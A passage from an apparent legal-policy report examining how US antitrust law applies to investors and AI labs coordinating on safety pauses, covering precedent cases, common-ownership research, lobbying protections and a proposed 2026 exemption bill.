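Threats would weaken this defence. If the funds promised to vote against the directors of any lab that released a failing model, the labs would no longer be free to ignore the test. The antitrust agencies object to investors who use votes to get a company to compete less, and delaying a finished product is a fairly clear example.

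### How an investor can create an agreement between labs

Competitors can make an illegal agreement without speaking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke agreement, a third party (the hub) deals with each competitor separately (the spokes) and arranges an agreement between them (the rim). An investor who owns shares in several labs and meets all their managers could easily become the hub without intending to.

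The classic case is the US Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), which the agencies also cited against the asset managers. A cinema operator sent a letter addressed by name to all eight film distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price and stop showing two feature films for one ticket. The Court held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that will necessarily restrain trade, knowing that the plan calls for joint action.

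The Court also expected the distributors to explain themselves. They had offered weak evidence when stronger evidence was available, and the Court inferred that the stronger evidence would have hurt them. An AI lab in the same position would want its executives to be able to testify that they made the decision for their own reasons.

This rule doesn't make every group letter legally risky. If the funds send three labs a letter that names all three and asks for better board oversight, the plan doesn't restrain trade even if every lab accepts. A letter asking all three to stop training larger models would look a lot like the cinema operator's letter.

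In *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wood, 2000), an appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the retailer. Toys "R" Us sold about 20% of all toys in the United States, at an average of 30% above cost, while warehouse clubs such as Costco added only about 9%. In 1992 Toys "R" Us began asking toy manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the products it stocked.

The manufacturers didn't want to give up a growing market, and each feared that its rivals would take the sales it gave up. Toys "R" Us solved this problem by carrying messages between them. One of its executives testified that the company had told manufacturers, in effect, "I'll stop if they stop." At least seven manufacturers joined on condition that their competitors did too, and Toys "R" Us then handled complaints about any that broke the agreement.

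The clubs' share of American toy sales fell from 1.9% in 1992 to 1.4% in 1995. Costco's toy sales grew by 51% in the two years before the boycott, then fell by 1.6% while its total sales kept growing.

The appeals court agreed that the manufacturers had made a horizontal agreement (one between competitors) and that it was per se illegal. It also upheld an order forbidding Toys "R" Us from passing one supplier's complaints, intentions or plans to another in order to arrange such agreements. A fund's lawyer could use that order to list what the fund should avoid doing in meetings with labs.

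In a partial dissent in *Toys "R" Us, Inc*, FTC commissioner Swindle saw strong evidence that the retailer had made a separate deal with each manufacturer, but very little evidence of a horizontal agreement among the manufacturers. Even Wood accepted that reasonable people could differ on the facts. Her court only had to decide whether the FTC had enough evidence for its conclusion, so another judge hearing similar evidence for the first time might side with the defendants.

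Toys "R" Us was also trying to hurt its own competitors, a selfish motive that the six funds lack. That might make a judge more sympathetic to the funds. But if they carried Lab A's promise to Lab B and came back with Lab B's answer, the legal problem would be the same, because the labs would have agreed to limit their output.

A single fund could do the same thing without partners. Investors who avoid coalitions for fear of antitrust law but discuss each lab's plans with its rivals may run a greater legal risk than a coalition that asks for better reporting.

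### Pausing if rivals pause

A conditional pause is attractive because no lab wants to stop alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

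The most detailed scheme comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
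5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The developers also hold back related research during the pauses. The third step causes most of the antitrust problems, because a lab whose model passed has to stop when a competitor's model fails.

Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of the scheme, and Felstead considered the legal risk of each:

- **Voluntary pausing.** The labs promise nothing but face public pressure to pause. This raises little concern, because a lab that really does decide alone hasn't made an agreement.
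- **A pausing agreement.** The labs sign a contract to test their models, notify each other of failures and pause. A court might well treat this as a plain output restriction and condemn it per se.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or anyone else's fails. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially with objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion, but one lab's failure still cuts another lab's output.
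- **A legal requirement.** The government orders the pause. Labs that obey the law don't break antitrust law by doing so.

The mutual auditor is structured like the arrangement in Toys "R" Us, because each lab has a separate contract with the auditor and each lab's promise depends on the others. The best argument for it is that some products can't exist unless competitors cooperate. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of a game before they can sell tickets to it, so courts apply the rule of reason to many of their agreements. Frontier AI may not be such a product, because labs already sell it without a pausing scheme.

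Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective could also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. These features are firm commitments, notice of failures, a way for labs to check on each other and a penalty for cheating.

That leaves voluntary pauses, and the six funds can supply some of the pressure for them. Each fund could tell Lab A that it would support a pause and wouldn't punish managers for the lost revenue. The offer shouldn't depend on what Labs B and C do, and the fund shouldn't share anyone's private answer with anyone else.

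Anthropic's public statement makes this a little harder to apply. A fund that repeats it to OpenAI reveals nothing new. But if OpenAI replies that it would pause on the same terms, and the fund relays that reply to Anthropic, the fund has started to negotiate an agreement between them.

### Why an owner of every lab might prefer a slower race

Common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, gives them less reason to want any one company to win.

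Suppose Lab A could release a risky model three months early. This would raise Lab A's value by $10 billion and lower the value of Labs B and C by $4 billion each, as customers switched to Lab A. An investor with 14% of Lab A and no shares in the others would gain $1.4 billion. The six funds would also gain $1.4 billion on Lab A, but they would lose $360 million on Lab B and $440 million on Lab C, for a net gain of $600 million.

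Now suppose the early release adds a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the six funds $1 trillion on their other investments. That is an expected loss of $1 billion, so the funds would expect to lose $400 million overall and would prefer Lab A to wait. If they owned no shares in Labs B and C, they would expect to gain $400 million and would prefer the early release.

Common ownership has made the funds more cautious, which is good for safety. But it did so because they would lose $800 million when Lab A took customers from its rivals, and antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. The $1 billion is a more respectable reason for waiting. A court would have trouble telling which reason motivated the funds, and customers would wait three more months for the model either way.

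Many real investors are in this position. By June 2026, about 90 venture firms and money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, including about 42% of OpenAI's investors, according to Shopifreaks' *Roughly 90 investors are backing both OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a count by WIRED. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) noted that investors used to regard backing two rival start-ups as taboo. Some critics want regulators to target the strategic investors first. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that cloud companies' stakes in the labs have weakened competition and that regulators should make the companies unwind them.

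Owning shares in other industries pulls in the opposite direction. In the model used by Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, managers care about their own company's profits and, to a lesser extent, about those of other companies that their shareholders own. The company's markup, or the part of its price above cost, is roughly proportional to:

s + (1 − s) × r − o

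Here s is the company's market share, r is the weight its managers put on rivals' profits, and o is the weight they put on profits in other industries. With three equal labs, s is one third. If managers ignore other companies' profits, the result is 0.33. If they value a dollar of a rival's profit at 30 cents, the result rises to 0.53, so the markup is 60% higher. If they also value a dollar of profit in other industries at 20 cents, the result falls back to 0.33.

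Other industries benefit when one industry sells more at lower prices. A pension fund that owns banks, hospitals and shops would like them to have cheap AI, so it has a reason to oppose a cartel of AI labs even if it also owns all the labs.

The model also assumes shareholders influence managers through their votes. Azar and Vives measure a shareholder's influence by how often its votes could decide an election, so anyone with 51% of the votes has complete control. By that measure, ordinary investors in Anthropic would have no influence on general stockholder votes, because the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes. Common ownership could still affect Anthropic through persuasion, but probably less than it would a company with scattered shareholders.

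### What happened to airline fares

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from US airlines, where researchers can compare fares route by route. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014, revised until 2018) found that ticket prices tended to rise when common ownership of the airlines on a route rose.

Critics think this result came from a flaw in the measure, which combines market shares with data on who owns and controls the airlines. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, replaced each part with false data in turn. The link to prices remained when the ownership data were false but disappeared when the market shares were false. They concluded that common ownership probably wasn't raising fares.

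Dennis and colleagues also questioned how the original study treated bankrupt airlines. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, and the study assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept full control. Dropping that assumption made the link to prices much weaker.

Azar and his co-authors replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the test with false data was faulty. The test was supposed to hold market shares fixed, but they showed that the false measure moved in the opposite direction to market shares, because airlines enter and leave routes over time.

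The newer study by Azar and Vives avoids part of this dispute by using a different measure, based on their model's weights. Azar and Vives also looked at changes in ownership caused by mergers between financial firms, which had little to do with any airline route. Fares rose when the same investors owned more of the competing airlines, and fell when the airlines' owners also held more of other industries. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own small stakes in almost every industry, lowered fares overall.

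The debate over airlines is unresolved, and evidence about fares may apply only weakly to AI models. But the newer results suggest that regulators have less reason to worry about pension funds with broad portfolios than about investors whose money is concentrated in a few labs. None of these studies covered investors who made a joint request, so they can't show whether the six funds' letter would do any harm.

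### How AI differs from coal

An AI plaintiff would have a harder time than the states in Texas v. BlackRock in proving harm to competition.

The parties would first dispute how to define the market. The states defined markets for two kinds of coal, and the managers didn't contest those definitions in their motion to dismiss. A plaintiff suing the six funds would probably define a market for frontier models, in which Labs A, B and C have few competitors. The funds would answer that many customers can use cheaper models, including ones that anyone can download. In a broad enough market, a delay at three labs might have little effect on competition.

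Output is also hard to measure. A tonne of coal in 2019 is much like a tonne in 2022, but a lab's output could mean the number of models it releases, the number of queries it answers or how capable its models are. If Lab A holds back a new model and keeps selling the old one, it may answer more queries than ever. The states could point to coal prices that rose while output fell. Kernodle cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that rising prices alone don't prove harm when output is growing, because growing demand could explain both. AI sales have been growing so fast that a plaintiff would often face this problem.

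The plaintiff would then have to show what the labs would have done without the funds. In the coal case, the two sides disputed whether 2019 or 2020 was the right baseline. AI has no normal year to use as a baseline, and labs often miss their own release dates. Labs that the funds own no shares in might provide a comparison, as private mines did for coal, especially if those labs kept releasing models while Labs A, B and C slowed down.

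The hardest question is whether delaying a model for safety tests reduces output or improves quality. Lower quality counts as a harm to competition, so the funds could argue that a model which passes its safety tests is a better product. This argument is convincing if the tests found that the model leaks customers' data, but less convincing for catastrophic risk, because most of the people a safer model protects aren't its customers. A company that uses AI to write software might prefer the new model today, even if it slightly raised the chance of a disaster for everybody.

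These difficulties would help the funds defend most of their requests. They would help much less if the funds had arranged an agreement among the labs to pause, because the Justice Department could then get a court order under the per se rule without defining a market or measuring output.

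## Can preventing a catastrophe justify or exempt an agreement?

Under American antitrust law, preventing a catastrophe probably doesn't excuse an agreement that restrains competition. The Supreme Court has rejected public safety as a defence and has told people seeking exemptions for good causes to ask Congress. A defendant can still benefit from a safety argument by showing that greater safety made a product better for its buyers. Investors are also free to lobby together for laws requiring the labs to take steps that they couldn't agree on among themselves without antitrust risk. A bill introduced in July 2026 would exempt some agreements to delay dangerous AI, but it isn't law.

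### The engineers' safety defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, which would endanger the public.

The Supreme Court refused in 1978 to consider whether this was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and Felstead applies that passage to AI. In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. A judge applying the rule of reason may ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for the industry.

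The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if their makers are careless, and the Court thought that exempting them would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab's lawyers would have to explain why AI should be treated differently from these products.

The Court has also rejected other social benefits as justifications. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two of Philadelphia's largest banks wanted to merge and argued that a bigger bank would help the local economy develop. The Court held that a merger which may substantially lessen competition can't be justified by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". Because the case was decided under Section 7, its reasoning could also apply to investors who use their shares to reduce competition.

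In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the association that runs American college sport defended its limits on the education-related benefits colleges could offer athletes. It asked for lenient antitrust treatment, arguing in part that it served social aims beyond making money. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, applied the ordinary rule of reason and ruled for the athletes.

These cases would make it very hard for the six pension funds in the earlier example to defend a pause agreement between labs by proving that it saved lives. If the judge treated the agreement as per se illegal, the funds couldn't offer a justification. Under the rule of reason they could, but only benefits to competition would count.

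### Cases that leave some room

Courts have sometimes upheld agreements that looked restrictive because they made a market work better.

In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court upheld an exchange rule that fixed the price of grain on its way to Chicago for part of each day. Members who wanted to buy this grain after the afternoon session had to offer that session's closing price until trading resumed the next morning. The Court allowed the rule because it covered few hours and a small share of the grain, and drew more buyers into open trading.

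The Court added that good intentions don't make a harmful rule lawful, although knowing the intention "may help the court to interpret facts and to predict consequences". Evidence that the funds cared about safety might therefore help persuade a judge that they were using an ambiguous letter to ask for better testing rather than fewer models.

In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court went further. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to decide together how much a shared applicant's family could pay. MIT argued that this let colleges spend limited money on poorer students. The trial judge ruled against MIT after a brief analysis, but the appeals court told the judge to fully examine whether the agreement had improved education and given poor students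 more choice.

MIT and the government settled before a new trial, so no court decided whether the justification was good enough. Congress then exempted much of the practice but let the exemption expire in 2022.

The appeals court took MIT's argument seriously because it could describe the social benefit as a better product and wider choice for students, who were the colleges' customers. That reasoning would apply less well to safety tests that mainly protect people other than the labs' customers.

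Safety standards are the most common example of lawful cooperation between competitors. Buyers can trust a product more if it meets a standard, and courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason. But companies have also used standards to keep out rivals. In 1980 a fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many cities and states adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. The steel pipe makers said they were worried about toxic fumes. A jury found that they had broken antitrust law and awarded a maker of plastic pipes $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

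In that case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and a fair process. The six funds would have trouble meeting those conditions if they wrote a test themselves. They own parts of Labs A, B and C, so a fourth lab that failed the test could accuse them of rigging it. They would do better to ask the labs to use a test from an independent standards body.

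A 2004 law gives such bodies some extra protection. If they notify the government of their work, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple damages. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part and probably wouldn't protect investors who did.

### Does it matter that AI would harm outsiders?

Felstead suggests that a court might view a pause more favorably if failed safety tests triggered it and outsiders monitored it. He reasons that AI's risks are catastrophic, widely spread and borne mostly by people who have no dealings with the labs.

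The best argument for treating AI differently is probably that it could harm people who never chose to use it. In the engineers' case, the Court reasoned that people who can choose between competing offers will get better safety as well as better prices. That reasoning works for somebody who wants a car with good brakes, but not for people who would die in a pandemic that a stranger designed with an AI model.

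Suppose Labs A, B and C agree to delay their next models. The delay costs their customers $500 million but removes a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected benefit is $10 billion, 20 times the cost. But if the customers would suffer only 1% of the damage, their share of the benefit is $100 million. A judge who counted only the effects on customers would find that the delay did five times as much harm as good.

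To uphold the agreement, the judge would have to accept that benefits to people outside the market can outweigh harm to the people in it. No court appears to have accepted this. The Supreme Court came close to ruling it out in the engineers' case, where the people who would benefit from safer engineering, such as drivers crossing a bridge, had rarely hired the engineer. The Court acknowledged that competition might occasionally produce bad results, but held that courts still couldn't consider whether competition was good.

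In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which antitrust experts answered whether AI safety agreements need special protection. One expert objected that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that doing so would invite the same treatment for other popular causes. Texas v. BlackRock shows why this is a realistic worry. Climate change also harms outsiders, so a judge who accepted the argument for AI would find it hard to reject the same argument in a case about coal.

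A lawsuit over an alleged slowdown may test these questions. In early September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and said some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company wouldn't wait for a waiver, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

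On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order that the companies stop. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, which suggests the plaintiffs think they can win even if the concerns are sincere.

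The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk. If the six funds announced that their plan needed an exemption and then went ahead without one, a plaintiff would use the announcement against them in the same way. The funds can instead ask their own lawyers in private whether the plan needs an exemption.

### Lobbying for a law instead

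Companies and investors may together ask the government for almost anything, even a law that would reduce competition. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In the first case, a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign against competing trucking companies. They disguised some of it as the work of independent citizens and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid people to campaign together for government action, even to hurt a rival. In the second case, large coal companies and a miners' union asked the labour secretary for a minimum wage that smaller companies would struggle to pay. The Court protected this too, in 1965.

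The protection depends mainly on whether the harm to competition comes from the government's decision or from private conduct.

| What the six funds do | Does the doctrine protect it? |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress to make every lab pause when a model fails a test | Yes, even if the law would raise prices |
| Ask a state to require outside audits | Yes |
| Ask the three labs to support the bill | Probably, if the labs agree on nothing except lobbying |
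| Ask the three labs to follow the bill's terms before it passes | No |
| Write a private safety standard and hope that states adopt it | Probably not |

The last row follows from *Allied Tube*. The steel manufacturers argued that their vote was an attempt to influence the cities and states that copied the code. The Court held that the doctrine didn't protect them, because the association was a private body and some of its members had a financial interest in the result.

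The doctrine also doesn't cover a sham, such as a series of baseless complaints meant to drive up a competitor's legal costs, or private pressure used to get a law. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The lawyers were free to ask the city for higher pay, but not to jointly refuse work until they got it. A court may also sometimes admit lobbying as evidence of why the parties did something else, so the funds should still be careful about how they describe their aims to Congress.

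Even so, lobbying is the safest way for investors to pursue a pause. The labs can't lawfully agree with each other to stop, but their shareholders can help pass a law that requires them all to. The drawback is that Congress may not act.

### Guidance and permission from officials

Antitrust agencies can also explain in advance what they will allow. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes give the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. These routes would help investors less.

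Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies wouldn't normally challenge, for instance because the participants had a combined market share of no more than 20%. The zones excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so they would have done little to protect a pause by the leading labs, which also have far more than 20% of the market for frontier models.

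The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and Ferguson said his predecessors had left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to the FTC.

Several groups asked for a section on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, wanted a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Following advice from a former FTC lawyer, it would exclude plain agreements on price or output. Its safe harbour might therefore not protect a pause.

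By August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, and experts were still asking for it in November.

A group with a specific plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, although in 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within seven days. The six funds could ask for a letter about a joint request for board oversight. They would have a good chance of a favourable reply, because the agencies have already described such talks as normal.

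A favourable letter wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing. Requesting one would also draw attention to the funds, and a refusal would leave them worse off than if they hadn't asked. A request makes more sense for a large coalition with a detailed plan than for two funds that want to write a letter of their own.

Congress has already passed a law for joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it limits liability to actual damages for those that notify the government. As Felstead points out, the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Investors could pay for a joint safety laboratory that met its conditions, but the Act wouldn't cover their demands on AI labs.

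Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The idea goes back to *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California program that kept raisins off the market to support their price. The Court held that Congress hadn't meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating their own economies.

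Later cases protect private companies only if the state clearly intends to replace competition with regulation and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. A law that merely allowed labs to agree on pauses would lack that supervision. One that required a state agency to review and approve each pause might meet both conditions. California's SB 53 gives each developer its own duties and doesn't authorise agreements between them.

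### What the 2026 bill would cover

The most direct solution would be an exemption from Congress. Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced such a bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect organisations that share information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit AI development, training or release to reduce those risks.

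The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where it seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these;
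- weak security that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

This is close to what investors mean by catastrophic risk. It leaves out bias, privacy and lost jobs, so the existing investor coalitions on AI ethics would have to keep any work under the exemption separate from their other work.

**Investors as "non-Federal entities".** The bill protects "non-Federal entities", as defined in a 2015 cybersecurity law. That definition includes private organisations of almost any kind, as well as state and local government bodies, so it should cover asset managers and public pension funds. It excludes foreign governments and their components. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which the country's central bank manages, might therefore get no protection.

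It is less clear whether the bill covers agreements between investors. Its sponsors had AI developers in mind, and *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Representative George Whitesides, describes it mainly as a way to stop foreign labs from copying American models. But the text doesn't require the parties to an agreement to make AI themselves. Six funds that agreed to press a lab for a delay could argue that they were coordinating to reduce a risk by delaying AI. A joint request for a fixed share of computing power would be harder to bring under the bill, because its aim is to support safety work rather than to limit a model.

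Parties to a delay must first send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need its approval, and there is no waiting period.

This would work well for a formal pause, but badly for the agreements investors are most likely to make by accident. In Texas v. BlackRock, Judge Kernodle inferred a possible agreement from memberships, votes and meetings. Investors wouldn't normally give notice of an agreement they don't think they have made. The funds could file a notice as a precaution, and a private plaintiff couldn't use it against them, because the bill reserves notices for the Attorney General's requests for court orders. But they would have to describe in advance a restriction they didn't think they had agreed on.

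**Exclusive purpose.** No more than an "insubstantial part" of the action may serve any other purpose. Investors may find this the hardest condition to meet, because they own shares to make money.

In the earlier example, the six funds wanted Lab A to delay its model because the delay avoided an expected loss of $1 billion from a disaster and a loss of $800 million from Lab A taking customers from Labs B and C. Avoiding the second loss accounts for 44% of the total benefit, which is a substantial share. The funds could reply that their purpose was to reduce the risk of disaster and that avoiding the second loss was only a side effect. A fund that owned shares in only one lab could prove this more easily than a fund that owned shares in all three.

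**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so defendants must prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose it requires. A judge usually can't decide this from the complaint alone, so the funds might have to hand over years of emails before a court decided whether the exemption applied. If they lost, they would still face triple damages.

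To keep the exemption, anyone who receives information under the bill must also use it only for AI security and have reasonable controls against other uses. If Lab B told a fund that its new model had failed a test and the fund then sold its shares in Lab B, the fund would probably lose the exemption. The fund would need to keep the people who talk to labs separate from the people who trade.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists boycotts, price-fixing, market allocation and monopolisation among the things that the bill wouldn't protect. In the bill's text, however, that exclusion applies only to the part about sharing information and assistance, not to the part about agreed delays. Investors who notified the Justice Department that they would withhold money from a lab until it paused might therefore argue that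 they were protected. Relying on this gap would be risky, because a court could easily decide that Congress hadn't meant to protect them.

**State law.** The 2015 definition of "antitrust laws" includes state antitrust laws as far as they are consistent with federal ones, and the bill adds that they are consistent to the extent that they don't conflict. The sponsors seem to have wanted the exemption to cover state antitrust claims too. But an attorney general could argue that a state law with no such exemption conflicts with federal law, so the exemption doesn't apply to it. Officials could also still use state consumer protection laws and blacklist laws such as Texas's SB 13 against a coalition, because neither are antitrust laws.

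The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration worried about China could readily argue that a delay by American labs might help Chinese labs catch up. The court could end the delay on this ground even if the parties had acted in good faith.

### Would an exemption protect safety or a cartel?

Supporters of the bill argue that legal doubt is stopping useful work. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' joint safety body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter the copying of their models. A Just Security article compares this with cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could share information about cyber threats, but companies still worried about private lawsuits, so Congress passed an exemption the next year.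 The article comes from people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

The comparison is convincing for sharing information but weaker for agreed delays, because a delay keeps a product from customers and a warning about a computer virus doesn't.

A forerunner of the bill was more cautious. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, protected exchanging information to coordinate a delay but didn't expressly protect the agreement itself. It required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Unlike the July bill, it let either of them remove the protection by finding that the parties were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

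Critics fear that the labs would use an exemption to protect their position. Most of the public criticism came in September, after Amodei's essay, and was about the labs' own request rather than the July bill. Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

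Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The steel manufacturers' vote is an example of this.

The critics' concern applies to investors as well as labs. A pause that raised the labs' profits would also raise the value of the funds' shares, and the funds might sincerely believe they were acting for safety. The bill partly addresses this by making defendants prove their purpose. But it sets no time limit on a delay, and it keeps notices out of the public record, so customers might not know that an agreement existed. A version that required government approval and ended each delay after a few months would be harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

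The bill's prospects are uncertain. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

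## May investors agree not to fund an AI lab?

Any investor may refuse to fund an AI lab and say why. Several investors may also bargain as a group over an investment they plan to make together. The legal risk comes from a broader agreement, in which investors who would otherwise compete to fund the labs promise each other to withhold money until a lab accepts their terms. If the terms concerned only safety, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, but no court seems to have considered such a case.

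### Four ways to withhold money

Suppose Lab D, a private company, wants to raise $10 billion shortly after a safety scandal.

A venture fund that turns Lab D down on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may generally choose whom it deals with and announce its conditions in advance. The fund can therefore say publicly that it invests only in labs that admit outside evaluators. A shareholder can sell for the same reason. Threatening to sell is riskier, and Vanguard promised in its settlement not to use such threats to influence a company.

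Ten funds might also turn Lab D down in the same week because they all read the same news. That isn't an agreement either, but a plaintiff would look for plus factors. A fund would look suspicious if it gave up a profitable investment to gain leverage that it would have only if the others also refused. A written policy against such investments, adopted before the round began, would be a good answer.

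If the ten funds instead agree to withhold new money until Lab D meets their safety terms, their agreement is close to a group boycott.

Investors could also agree to sell shares they already own. This takes no money from the company, because somebody else buys the shares. If five funds each sold 0.1% of Anthropic at its listing value of $1.5 trillion, $7.5 billion of shares would change hands and Anthropic's cash would stay the same. The sale would hurt the company only if the share price fell far enough to make raising new money more expensive. A joint sale is therefore less likely to harm competition than a joint refusal to provide new money, but it gives investors less influence.

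### When is a group boycott per se illegal?

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled a member without explaining why. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as per se illegal. It noted that the boycotts it had treated that way usually cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete. In those cases, the boycotters were often dominant in their market, and they had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. The rule of reason would apply unless the expelled member showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential.

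A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court considered a boycott of customers rather than competitors. Dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it said mostly covered powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to stop them dealing with a competitor. It still ruled against the dentists, because they had withheld something that insurers wanted and that competing dentists would have supplied. It rejected their argument that insurers would make bad medical decisions from X-rays alone.

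An agreement among funds to refuse capital over safety looks more like the dentists' agreement than a classic boycott. The funds want to stop Lab D from finding a fund that will invest without the safety terms, just as the dentists wanted to stop insurers from finding a more cooperative dentist. Because the funds aren't trying to destroy a rival fund, they could probably avoid the per se rule, but still lose the case.

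The risk would be greater if a strategic investor such as Google joined. Google owns a rival lab, so if it agreed with the funds to deny Lab D money or computing power, a competitor would be helping to cut Lab D off from something it needs. That would be much closer to the kind of boycott courts condemn per se.

### Does a good cause help?

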